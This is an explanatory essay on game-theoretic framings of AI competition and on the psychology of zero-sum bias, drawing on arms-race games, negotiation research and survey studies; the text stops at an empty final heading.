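# Zero-sum bias and strictly competitive framings of AI competition

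## What makes a game zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other side loses. In two-player poker, for example, every chip one player wins comes from the other's stack. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. People often describe the competition to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as roughly zero-sum, whether it is between companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or between countries, above all the United States and China.

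There is some reason to doubt that one side's gain in AI competition is the other's loss. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports the economist Jason Furman's view that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is a problem for everyone. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that winning the race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits. Neither remark settles the question. Settling it requires writing down what each side gets from each possible outcome, and game theory has a simple notation for this.

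### Players, payoffs and pure conflict

A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as a person, a firm or a government. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in the small games below is a choice between two options. Players may also mix their options, for instance by tossing a coin. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. When chance affects the outcome, players go by the average (or "expected") payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, though the result can still be bad for everybody. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the mathematician John Nash with suggesting this equilibrium in 1951 as a general solution for games.

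In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match and B wins if they differ. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's, as in ProofWiki's *Matching Pennies is Strictly Competitive*:

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two players' payoffs in every cell add up to zero. A should show heads half the time, at random, and keep the choice secret. If A shows heads more often than tails, an observant B can profit by showing tails. If A shows heads exactly half the time, A's average payoff is zero whatever B does.

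A player using minimax reasoning considers the worst result each strategy could produce against any play by the opponent, including strategies that choose among options at random, and picks the one whose worst result is least bad. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, the most one player can guarantee itself this way equals the least the other can hold it to. Neither player therefore gains by departing from its minimax strategy against an opponent who reasons the same way.

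If two shops divide 100 customers between them, their payoffs add up to 100 in every outcome, which makes the game constant-sum. It is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting 50 from every payoff makes each total zero without changing either shop's incentives.

A strictly competitive game is a two-player game in which whatever one player prefers, the other disprefers. This sounds like a wider class, because the definition contains nothing about sums. It turns out to be the same class. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that in any such game B's payoffs are A's payoffs with the sign reversed, multiplied by some positive number and shifted by a constant:

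*B's payoff = −λ × (A's payoff) + μ, with λ > 0.*

So the game is zero-sum once both players' payoffs are suitably rescaled. Theorists had relied on this result since the 1950s, but Adler and colleagues could find no proof in the literature. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) has since extended it beyond games with finitely many options.

In practice, the theorem means that one cannot always recognise a zero-sum game by adding up the cells. If we multiply B's payoffs in matching pennies by 7 and add 3, B gets 10 for a win and −4 for a loss, and the cells add up to 9 or −3, but neither player should play any differently. The conflict is total if there is no pair of outcomes that both players rank the same way, whatever the cells add up to.

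"Outcomes" has to include gambles here, and this is easy to miss. Suppose two companies are in court over a patent, and each values winning at 10, a settlement at 8 and losing at 0. Their rankings of the three results are exactly opposed. But if the trial is a coin toss, it is worth 5 to each of them, and both would rather settle. Khan and colleagues warn of just this: opposed rankings of the plain outcomes do not guarantee opposed rankings once chance comes in. It is a demanding condition, and a good many bitter rivals would fail it. (It is also a condition on two players. With three, even payoffs that always total zero leave room for two to gain together at the expense of the third.)

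### Three games of mixed motives

In a general-sum game, the total payoff varies with the outcome, so players can gain or lose together. Three small examples recur in writing about arms races and AI.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can keep faith with the other (cooperate) or inform (defect). The numbers are those of Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*:

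| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. So A should defect, B should too, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

That is the advice for a single round between players who cannot bind themselves. Skyrms also works out a repeated version, in which each round has a 60 percent chance of leading to another. Let the players choose between defecting always and a "trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two trigger players expect 7.5 each over the whole series. A constant defector who meets a trigger player expects 7 and leaves the trigger player with 4, while two constant defectors expect 5 each. Now it pays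 to cooperate with a cooperator. (If the chance of another round falls below one half, it stops paying.)

Those new numbers have the form of a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's about hunters who need each other to bring down a deer but can each catch a hare alone:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

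The game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 times the probability that B hunts stag, and hunting hare yields 3 whatever B does, so A should hunt stag if that probability is above three quarters.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face:

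| | B swerves | B drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each player should do the opposite of what the other will do. If neither can predict the other's move, the equilibrium is for each to swerve half the time, which gives them an average of 2 apiece and a crash one time in four. Apart from the names of the moves, this table differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the bottom right-hand cell, where 2, 2 has become 0, 0. Making the shared bad outcome worse changes the best strategy from "always defect" to "defect only if the other will not", which is why the analysis of an AI race depends so much on how bad a shared catastrophe would be.

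### Why promises need a common interest

The economist Thomas Schelling, writing with nuclear deterrence in mind, treats pure conflict as a special case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He says it would arise in "a war of complete extermination, otherwise not even in war". In his view, most international conflicts are "mixed-motive" games. The adversaries want different things but share an interest in avoiding certain outcomes, so they bargain even while they fight.

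Matching pennies shows why players in a zero-sum game have nothing to bargain about. A wins if the two coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose A announces that it will show heads. If B believes this and shows tails, B wins if the announcement is true and A wins if it is false. A therefore has no announcement that it would want to make and B would want to believe, and B can protect itself from all of them by tossing its coin. A promise is no better, because A would lose whatever B gained from it. An agreement would either leave one player with less than that player could guarantee alone or leave both where they started. Schelling concludes that threats and promises are of no consequence in such games, where secrecy is especially valuable.

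In the prisoner's dilemma, promises can make both players better off. If only A promises to cooperate, B defects and gets 4, while A gets 1. If both promise to cooperate and keep their promises, each gets 3 instead of the 2 they would get if both defected. Schelling finds that when players choose simultaneously in a game like this, both must make promises to reach the better outcome.

Agreements are hard to enforce because someone must be able to detect a breach and someone must be able to punish it. Schelling cites the disarmament talks after the Second World War, where even two governments that badly wanted an agreement might find no way to verify compliance. One remedy is to divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that a party gains less by cheating at any step than it would get from completing the rest.

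A stag hunt needs less enforcement, because once both hunters have said "stag" and believe each other, neither gains by hunting hare instead. The hard part is getting them to believe each other. Skyrms mentions a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for the hares. In that variant, a hunter has some reason to say "stag" even if it plans to hunt hare, so saying it is weaker evidence of what the hunter will do.

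In chicken, threats matter. If one driver is visibly going too fast to stop, the other can get 1 by giving way or 0 by crashing, and so will give way. The tactic depends on the common interest in not crashing, so it would be useless against someone who wanted a collision. It also shows that communication does not always help everyone in a mixed game, since a driver who never notices the threat will not give way to it.

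### What a player loses by guarding against the worst

Suppose a player applies minimax reasoning from matching pennies to the stag hunt. Hunting stag could yield as little as 0, while hunting hare guarantees 3, so the player hunts hare. If the other player has hunted stag, the cautious player gets 3 instead of 4, and the other gets 0 instead of 4. If both are cautious, each gets 3 instead of 4 for as long as they reason this way.

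In matching pennies, the same caution loses the player nothing against a competent opponent, because the opponent wants the player's worst outcome. A stag hunter has no such motive, since leaving a partner alone with the stag means giving up a point. Guarding only against the worst case in a stag hunt therefore amounts to planning for a partner who would give up a point to do harm.

Hunting hare can still be reasonable. A player who thinks the other equally likely to do either thing should hunt hare, as Skyrms notes, since stag is then worth only 2. Trust is also harder in larger groups. If a hunt fails unless ten others all stay at their posts, and they decide independently, each must be more than 97 percent reliable before joining is worth more than a hare. The worst-case rule is flawed because it ignores evidence about what others will do. Someone who follows it will hunt hare even when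 99 percent sure of a single partner, although the expected value of hunting stag is then 3.96.

### The contest, the belief and the words

People use "zero-sum" to describe contests, beliefs about contests and ways of talking about contests, and these uses are easy to confuse.

Whether a contest is zero-sum depends on the possible outcomes and on how the players value them, which may not match the points they score. When planning experiments, Schelling noticed that two people who play only each other tend to play for the higher score of the two, so a mixed-motive game has to be set up as a tournament in which each player's own total counts. If both players in the stag hunt above care only about the difference between their scores, A's payoff is 0 when their choices match, −3 when A hunts stag alone, and 3 when A hunts hare while B hunts stag. B's payoffs are the reverse, so the game is zero-sum,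 and hare is never the worse choice. Whether competition over advanced AI is zero-sum therefore depends heavily on whether a government wants the technology for what it can do or for the sake of being ahead.

A zero-sum belief holds, rightly or wrongly, that one party's gains come at another's expense. Zero-sum bias is the tendency to hold that belief about a situation that is not zero-sum, so diagnosing the bias requires working out the payoffs first. Even experts on conflict can miss that a game may be mixed. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who became a British defence minister, told Schelling that he had not grasped that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum until he read Schelling's book. He had known that enemies could have common interests, but had thought of those interests as separate from the conflict. Experience can also fail to correct such a mistake. If two stag hunters each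 take the other for an enemy, both will hunt hare, and each will see the other doing what an enemy would have done.

Calling AI competition a "race" or a "Sputnik moment" is not evidence about its payoffs. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model in January 2025, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the US Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. On the Chinese side, Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) discusses whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without letting rivalry become permanent confrontation. "Race" describes an order of finishing, and both runners might end up better off, or both worse off. Such language isn't sure evidence of what the speaker believes either, since a politician may talk of a race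 to win a budget.

The name of a mixed game may still affect how people play it, because the players have to form expectations of each other from whatever clues they have, and the name is one of them. In chess, by contrast, Schelling observes that it makes no difference whether people call the game "chess" or "civil war", or what the pieces look like.

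## Why people see one side's gain as the other's loss

The University of Guelph in Canada does not let teachers limit the number of high grades they give. Teachers grade work against a fixed standard, so one student's A does not make another student less likely to get one. This makes the university a good place to look for zero-sum bias, because students who see grading there as zero-sum are mistaken.

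Meegan (2010), in *Zero-sum bias*, showed 556 Guelph students the presentation grades of the first 19 people in a class of 20 and asked them to predict the twentieth. Half saw mostly high grades and half saw a symmetrical spread. Because the students knew nothing about the last presenter, mostly high grades should have raised their predictions by suggesting a generous marker, but they lowered them. Meegan's test statistics imply that 66 of the 278 students who saw mostly high grades (24 percent) predicted a D or an F, against 12 of the 278 who saw the symmetrical spread (4 percent). Still, half of the first group predicted an A or a B, so the bias was far from universal.

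A second experiment, with 308 students, counted against the idea that people make this mistake without thinking about rivalry, because they expect grades to even out, much as gamblers expect red after a run of black. If that were the reason, students who saw mostly low grades should have made hopeful predictions. Instead, 15 percent of them predicted a D or an F, compared with 4 percent of those who saw the symmetrical spread. The students apparently felt that other people's As left fewer good grades available, but not that other people's Ds left more.

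### Bargains and purchases

Negotiation researchers call the same error the fixed-pie bias. Suppose a firm and a new recruit are negotiating a salary and a start date. An early start is worth $3,000 to the firm and costs the recruit $500. If the recruit agrees to start early for an extra $1,500 in pay, the firm comes out $1,500 ahead and the recruit $1,000 ahead. A recruit who assumes that anything good for the firm must be bad for them will haggle over pay and never propose this trade.

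In classic experiments published in 1990, Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie had people bargain over several issues at once and asked them what they thought the other side wanted. Most assumed at first that the two sides' interests were opposed, and those who learned otherwise early on earned more. The mistake is partly a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what the other party wants. It can persist even after a good offer. Negotiators who see interests as opposed tend to discount advantageous proposals because the other side made them, according to research reviewed by Davidai and Ongis (2019) in *The politics of zero-sum thinking*.

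Some people see even an ordinary purchase as a loss for the buyer. In *Win–Win Denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021), participants read about simple sales and said whether each party ended up better or worse off. The paper's supplement reports that when Sam paid Matt $33,000 for a Toyota, 52 percent said both men gained, while 40 percent said Matt gained and Sam lost. On average, participants rated Sam as no better off than before (−0.02, against 3.09 for Matt). The share who saw a gain for both sides was highest for a haircut, at 61 percent, and lowest for a bottle of olive oil and a chocolate bar, at 47 percent each.

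The correct answer is less clear-cut here than in the Guelph study, because economists infer that Sam gained from his choice to buy, and people sometimes regret buying a car. But regret would not explain why participants were much surer that the seller gained than that the buyer did; they seem to have counted the money and overlooked the value of the car.

### Liberals, conservatives and the status quo

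Davidai and Ongis asked why American conservatives seem more prone to zero-sum thinking on some subjects and liberals on others. They proposed that people see a situation as zero-sum when doing so helps their side, so conservatives do it when someone challenges the existing order and liberals do it when someone upholds it. They ran six studies with 3,223 participants, 17 of whom they excluded from the analysis.

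The first study used answers from 2,128 Americans to the World Values Survey, which asks respondents to place themselves between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and the view that wealth can grow for everyone. The more left-wing respondents said they were, the closer they placed themselves to the zero-sum end, even after allowing for income and class. In each of the other five studies, participants judged either something that upholds the status quo or something that challenges it. The table shows the correlation between conservatism and zero-sum belief. A positive correlation means that conservatives were more zero-sum, and a negative one means that liberals were.

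| Subject (upholding / challenging the status quo) | Participants | Upholding | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of wealth / progress for women and minorities | 199 | −0.27 | 0.61 |
| Pro-business / pro-immigration policies | 200 | −0.44 | 0.35 |
| Gains by the rich / gains by immigrants | 186 | −0.46 | 0.27 |
| White / Black advancement | 296 | −0.33 | 0.35 |
| Employers seeking profit / employees seeking higher wages | 197 | −0.17 | 0.44 |

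The sign flips every time, although the −0.17 falls short of conventional statistical significance. In the most telling study, on race, one group read that the easier it is for Black students to get into college, the harder it becomes for white students, and another group read the same sentence with the races swapped. Both sentences are true if colleges have a fixed number of places and doubtful if they don't, so the number of places can't explain why conservatives agreed more with one version and liberals with the other.

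Davidai and Ongis ran a further study to check whether participants were only cheering for a side. Participants saw some statements that Black Americans had gained influence at white Americans' expense and others that Black Americans had simply gained influence. Ideology predicted agreement with the first kind (a correlation of 0.31) but not with the second (0.06). This is some evidence that the link with ideology depends on the claim that one group gained at the other's expense. It doesn't show that participants believed the statements they agreed with, and Davidai and Ongis concede that some people may use zero-sum claims purely to persuade. The pattern also didn't hold for 26 percent of liberals and 43 percent of conservatives.

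### Scarcity, threat and things people overlook

*The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) sorts the proposed causes into three groups: a sense of scarcity, a sense of threat, and a lack of deliberation.

The oldest explanation is scarcity. In the 1960s the anthropologist George Foster argued that villagers in rural Mexico saw all good things as limited, so that a neighbour's good fortune had to come out of someone else's share. Davidai and Tepper report that zero-sum beliefs are more common where national income is low or inflation is high. In experiments, giving people bleak economic forecasts strengthens the belief, as does prompting them to compare themselves with someone richer. Believing that a resource is scarce has much the same effect whether or not it is. For example, people who wrongly think that an economy contains a fixed number of jobs conclude that immigrants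 must be taking them from citizens.

Meegan suggests that zero-sum thinking may have evolved among hunter-gatherers, for whom food, mates and rank were often limited, though he adds that his experiments can't establish this. But people are more likely to see a winner and a loser in a cash sale than in a barter, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If zero-sum thinking came from our ancestors' conditions, it should be strongest for barter, which is much older than money.

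Threat can also lead people to see a situation as zero-sum. People who expect a competitive counterpart in a negotiation are more likely to see it as zero-sum than people who expect a friendly one, and employees become more inclined to zero-sum thinking under a domineering boss. The example closest to AI competition comes from experiments by Roberts and Davidai, summarised by Davidai and Tepper. Americans often believe that China gains at the expense of the United States, but are less likely to believe that it gains at the expense of countries in which they have no stake. When the experimenters affirmed that the United States had the advantage over China, participants became less likely to see relations between the two countries as zero-sum.

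These beliefs were also one-sided, since people thought that other countries gained at their own country's expense but not the reverse. In a zero-sum game, every American gain would also be a Chinese loss, so this view isn't strictly zero-sum. It looks more like a fear of being the loser. The students at Guelph were similarly one-sided, noticing other people's high grades but not their low ones.

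The third cause is that people overlook the other party's reasons for making the exchange. They can see the olive oil leave the shop and the money enter the till, but not the buyer's reason for preferring the oil to $8. This would explain why barter looks fairer, since each person visibly leaves with something. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which prompting participants to think about people's different priorities and preferences made them less likely to deny that both sides gained. Similarly, people are less likely to think that companies profit at society's expense after being asked to consider how profits might pay for better or cheaper products. Of the three explanations, this one depends least on emotion, since a calm person with nothing at stake could still misjudge the example of Sam's car.

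Economic inequality may be a fourth cause, or a mixture of the others. Davidai and Tepper cite then-unpublished experiments by Davidai in which high inequality led people to see economic success as zero-sum. Inequality alone doesn't imply that one person's gain is another's loss. If one worker's pay rises from $50,000 to $100,000 and another's from $50,000 to $60,000, the gap has grown by $40,000 and both are better off. But if the second worker judges their own position by comparison with the first, they will feel worse off, and can easily come to think that the first gained at their expense.

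### Family and national history

Experiments can show what changes a belief briefly. To find out where lasting differences in zero-sum thinking come from, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023 for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026). They asked whether gains for one ethnic group, for non-citizens, for one trading country or for one income class generally come at the expense of others, and combined the four answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average was 0.51 and the standard deviation was 0.21. They also asked respondents about their parents' and grandparents' lives.

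People whose families had risen thought in less zero-sum terms. Respondents placed their current and childhood households on a five-step scale of income relative to other families, and each step up from childhood to the present was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower. A rise from grandparents to parents, or in the generation before that, showed a similar association. Falling had no detectable opposite effect, and Chinoy and colleagues do not settle why.

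Immigrants averaged 0.47 on zero-sum thinking, compared with 0.52 for people with no immigrant parents or grandparents. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 also scored slightly lower, even after accounting for whether the family had itself immigrated. Chinoy and colleagues think that seeing immigrants do well without making anyone poorer may have taught their neighbours that wealth can be created rather than taken from others.

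Slavery is the reverse case, since the enslaver takes what the enslaved person loses. Black respondents scored about 0.05 higher than white ones, and among Black respondents, those who knew of enslaved ancestors scored about 0.02 higher than the rest. This second comparison is rough because 44 percent said they didn't know. The difference was largest among white respondents, where the 6 percent who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.14 higher, though the definition included wartime internment and indentured service. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that racism after slavery affected all Black Americans, whatever their ancestry, which would shrink the gap among them. Careless answers to the online survey could also have contributed, though the main results held when the researchers kept only the most attentive respondents.

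Young Americans are more zero-sum in their thinking than older ones. This could be because people become less zero-sum as they age, or because the generations grew up in different conditions. American history fits the second explanation, since the incomes of the poorer half of the population grew quickly before 1970 and slowly afterwards. But data from the United States alone can't separate the two explanations, because Americans of the same age grew up with the same national growth rates. Chinoy and colleagues therefore used the World Values Survey to compare people of the same age who grew up with different growth rates. After accounting for age, those who had experienced faster growth in their first 20 years were less zero-sum. Childhood conditions therefore seem to matter, but only slightly. Growth that was five percentage points a year faster, an enormous difference, was associated with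 a zero-sum score about 0.02 lower.

None of this evidence is experimental, and most of the associations are small. In the analyses of family mobility, the family measures, demographic details and party affiliation together explained at most 17 percent of the variation in zero-sum thinking among Americans, so something else must explain most of it.

Political messages may be one reason people see one side's gain as the other's loss. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (2025) presents a model in which media platforms that match persuasive messages with like-minded audiences make people's worldviews diverge, and can help a worldview persist after the conditions that suited it have gone. It gives the British campaign slogan "Take Back Control" as an example, since the slogan implied that money sent to the European Union was simply lost to Britain.

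### A general mindset or a response to the situation

Researchers disagree about whether seeing trade as zero-sum reflects a trait or an opinion about trade. In 2015 Joanna Różycka-Tran and colleagues published a scale of belief in life as a zero-sum game and used it in 37 countries. Respondents rate eight statements, including one that compares life to a tennis game, in which a person wins only when others lose. Countries where people agreed more with the statements had lower incomes and weaker civil liberties.

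Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Sum Mindset & Its Discontents*, gave the scale to 821 Americans and concluded that its three statements about money measured something different from its five about life in general. People agreed considerably more with the statements about money, and a statistical model with two factors fitted the answers far better than a model with one. The researchers kept the five general statements as a measure of mindset. People who scored high on it were more inclined to see hostility in an ambiguous event, such as a stranger bumping into them, though the score alone explained only about 6 percent of the variation. The researchers suspect that the belief reinforces itself because people who expect antagonism behave in ways that produce it. Andrews Fearon's doctoral thesis of the same title, which draws on more than 10,000 participants in six countries,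 reports that the mindset predicted zero-sum thinking across time and in many domains.

The American survey gives this some support. People who gave a zero-sum answer to one of the four questions tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57, and a single factor accounts for slightly over half of the variation in the answers. Some people agree with any survey statement, which would produce the same pattern, but Chinoy and colleagues tried other wordings and their main results held. But the index correlated at only 0.18 with the World Values Survey's question about getting rich at others' expense. A single question is therefore likely to measure mostly something other than a general mindset.

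A fair amount of evidence also suggests that zero-sum thinking is not mainly a trait. In Davidai and Ongis's studies, the correlations changed sign with the wording, which should not happen if it were. Barnes (2022), in *Taxing the rich*, sorted survey respondents by their whole pattern of answers about the economy and found seven types, none of which was consistently zero-sum. The most common type, at 29 percent, was mildly positive-sum. In the 2024 US presidential election, zero-sum beliefs about social identities predicted people's choice of candidate but zero-sum beliefs about the economy did not, according to *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*. When men perceive discrimination against men, they come to see relations between the sexes as more zero-sum, but they do not come to see life in general that way.

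Davidai and Tepper think that general and subject-specific zero-sum beliefs both exist and that each may shape the other. That seems right, and the two sides' evidence is compatible, because a moderate general tendency still allows people's answers to vary with the subject and the wording. The general tendency may matter for national rivalry, since people who score high on the American index are more supportive of defence spending, and countries with stronger zero-sum beliefs devote more of their budgets to the military. But anyone who wants to know whether an official sees AI as zero-sum should ask about AI specifically.

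### When a zero-sum belief is accurate

Agreeing with a zero-sum statement is not necessarily a mistake, because some situations are zero-sum. Smithson and Shou (2016), in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, give the example of a cake, where a larger piece for one child leaves less for the other. Chinoy and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and use "zero-sum thinking", which also covers the belief that the other side loses more than the first gains. Such thinking would be hard to call a bias in people whose ancestors were slaves, since slaveholders gained at their ancestors' expense.

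Slow growth can make zero-sum beliefs true for a while. Suppose a country's total income rises from 100 to 101 in a year, and the income of its richest tenth rises from 30 to 33. Everyone else's income then falls from 70 to 68. If the total had risen to 105 instead, everyone else would have had 72. A young person who grew up in an economy like the first and believes that the rich gain at others' expense may be describing it quite well, and would be wrong only to apply that belief to an economy like the second.

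Whether a situation is zero-sum can also depend on how much of it one counts. A college has a fixed number of places this autumn but could add more over ten years. Andrews Fearon and colleagues point out that even in tennis, the loser gets the exercise. They take this to show that purely zero-sum situations are rare, which is reasonable, although the exercise doesn't matter to a player who cares only about the trophy.

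Meegan qualifies his own discovery by pointing out that whole classes rarely get very high grades, even at Guelph, because students' work is seldom uniformly excellent. A student who acts as though top marks were scarce will therefore not often be wrong. Meegan also worries that people who have heard of zero-sum bias will use it to dismiss accurate complaints, since some trades do leave one side worse off. Someone who defends a trade agreement has to show that it is likely to benefit both countries, not just say that its opponents are biased.

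### What weakens the belief

The simplest remedy is to tell people the rules. In Meegan's third experiment, 368 students saw the run of high grades that had misled the first group, and half of them also read a reminder that the university does not limit the number of As. Of those who read the reminder, 8 percent predicted a D or an F, compared with 22 percent of those who did not. In the first experiment, 4 percent had done so after seeing a symmetrical spread of grades, so the reminder removed most of the excess pessimism. Predictions of As and Bs also rose, but too little to be statistically reliable. Guelph's students were probably easier to persuade than most people would be about trade or AI, because the reminder came from a written rule that they had no reason to dispute, and neither trade nor AI has such a rulebook.

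In less clear-cut situations, the remedies that Davidai and Tepper report mostly work by making people think for longer. Negotiators are less likely to assume a fixed pie when they know they will have to explain their judgements. The same is true when more than two parties are negotiating, perhaps because negotiators then have to work out what each one wants. People are less likely to see international trade as zero-sum when they are asked to trace its later effects, such as the return of the money as investment. People with training in economics are also much less likely to see trade or immigration as zero-sum. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the training, since people who choose to study economics may differ from the start.

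Other remedies are hard to apply to both sides at once. Reassuring Americans that their country is ahead of China softened their view of the relationship, but nobody can honestly tell both countries that they are ahead. Davidai and Ongis found that presenting an issue as a defence of the status quo makes conservatives see it as less zero-sum and liberals see it as more so. They suggest describing a policy differently to each audience, but this may be hard to keep up when each audience can hear what the other is told.

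Nearly all of these results come from studies done in a single sitting. Davidai and Tepper call for research on remedies that last and work on a large scale, and for more experiments on what zero-sum beliefs cause, since much of that evidence is still correlational. Meegan thinks that changing the situation rather than the argument, by putting rivals where they must gain or lose together, might reduce the bias, though he had not tested this. Muzafer Sherif and colleagues created such a situation in the Robbers Cave experiment of the 1950s, when they set two groups of boys at a summer camp against each other and then gave them tasks that neither group could manage alone.

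## How people misjudge what their rivals want

In a stag hunt, both players most want to catch the stag together, so a player who hunts hare does so because they doubt the other will hunt stag. If both are too pessimistic about each other, each ends up with a hare even though both wanted the stag. In an arms race, hunting stag corresponds to holding back and hunting hare to building more weapons.

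### How sure a player has to be

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the three-quarters threshold for hunting stag comes from the costs of two mistakes. Trusting wrongly means hunting stag alone, which yields 0 instead of 3 and so costs 3. Distrusting wrongly means hunting hare while the other waits by the stag, which yields 3 instead of 4 and so costs 1:

*threshold = cost of trusting wrongly ÷ (cost of trusting wrongly + cost of distrusting wrongly) = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 3/4.*

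Suppose that 90 percent of possible partners have these payoffs, while the other 10 percent always hunt hare. If everyone in the 90 percent hunts stag, doing so is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare. But if each of them thinks that only 60 percent of the others will hunt stag, it seems to be worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so they all hunt hare. Two players who both wanted the stag then get 3 each when they could have had 4.

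A player who knows exactly what others want can also fail to cooperate, which is why second-order beliefs matter so much in a stag hunt. Someone who knows that the true figure is 90 percent, but thinks everyone else believes it is 60, should expect the others to hunt hare and should therefore hunt hare too.

### Other people's gains and other people's beliefs

Americans tend to think that China gains at their expense, but not that they gain at China's. This is part of a wider pattern. Roberts and Davidai (2022), in *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in seven studies of relations between countries, political parties, negotiators and colleagues. It appeared whether the same people judged both directions or different people judged each. Americans even thought that the whole world, China included, gains when the United States does. Republicans and Democrats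 each thought that the other party's success benefits only its own voters, but that their own party's success benefits everyone.

An American could defend the belief about China by arguing that the two countries would use their power differently. That defence works less well for the parties, since Republicans and Democrats can't both be right. The more threatened participants felt, the more they thought the other side's gains came at their expense, but feeling threatened did not change what they thought about their own side's gains.

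People also overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are. *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants. Seven established the overestimate, using both explicit and implicit measures. Two more traced it to a habit of thinking about others in the abstract, as purely self-interested agents. In the last three, people who overestimated others' zero-sum beliefs cooperated less, both in abstract games and in more everyday settings. The drop in cooperation was statistically significant, but not necessarily large.

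People may play down their own zero-sum beliefs because such beliefs are unflattering, which would make others seem more zero-sum by comparison. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the implicit measures showed the gap too. Seeing others as selfish shouldn't by itself lead to the mistake. A purely selfish player in a stag hunt still prefers the stag, which the players can only catch by cooperating. People who infer "they want me to lose" from "they care only about themselves" must already be assuming that the game is zero-sum.

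In a related experiment, Chen and Lu (2025, *Competition penalty*) found that observers overestimate how much competitors sabotage their opponents. The observers seem to have thought mostly about the prize and too little about the competitors' wish to look competent, which winning by sabotage would do little to satisfy.

Yang and colleagues suggest correcting the overestimate by telling people what others really believe. That may work among students or co-workers, whose beliefs can be surveyed. It is harder between governments, which have reasons not to be fully candid about their aims.

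### The perceptual dilemma

During the Cold War, researchers commonly modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Scott Plous thought that this was wrong about what the superpowers wanted. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed the US Senate and a group of people who stood in for Soviet political elites, and also reviewed political declarations from both countries. The results suggested that each side liked mutual disarmament best but thought that the other would most like to be the only one armed. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. In its simplest form, the rankings look like this, with 1 as the best outcome:

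| Outcome for one side | How that side ranks it | How its rival thinks it ranks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both disarm | 1 | 2 |
| It alone is armed | 2 | 1 |
| Both arm | 3 | 3 |
| It alone is disarmed | 4 | 4 |

The middle column is a stag hunt and the right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. They differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but a country with the right-hand ranking will arm whatever its rival does. Each side is therefore certain that the other will arm, so it arms too and gets its third choice.

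The evidence for this is only suggestive. Senators answering a survey have good reason to rank mutual disarmament first, since it is the respectable answer and commits them to nothing. The evidence on the Soviet side comes from stand-ins and public statements. Similar doubts apply to what US and Chinese officials say about each other's AI plans.

Behaviour is harder to fake than words, and an experiment suggests how it can help distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a perceptual dilemma. Plous (1987), in a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, placed participants in one of the two games against a strategy that either matched their moves from the start or cooperated unconditionally for a while before matching. Matching alone kept the competition going in both games. Cooperating first produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's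 dilemma.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a unilateral concession mostly gives the rival a chance to exploit it, but in a perceptual dilemma it is also evidence against the rival's false belief about what the other side wants. A government that doesn't know which situation it is in could learn something by making a concession small enough that losing it would do little harm, then watching how its rival responds.

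### Offers from an adversary

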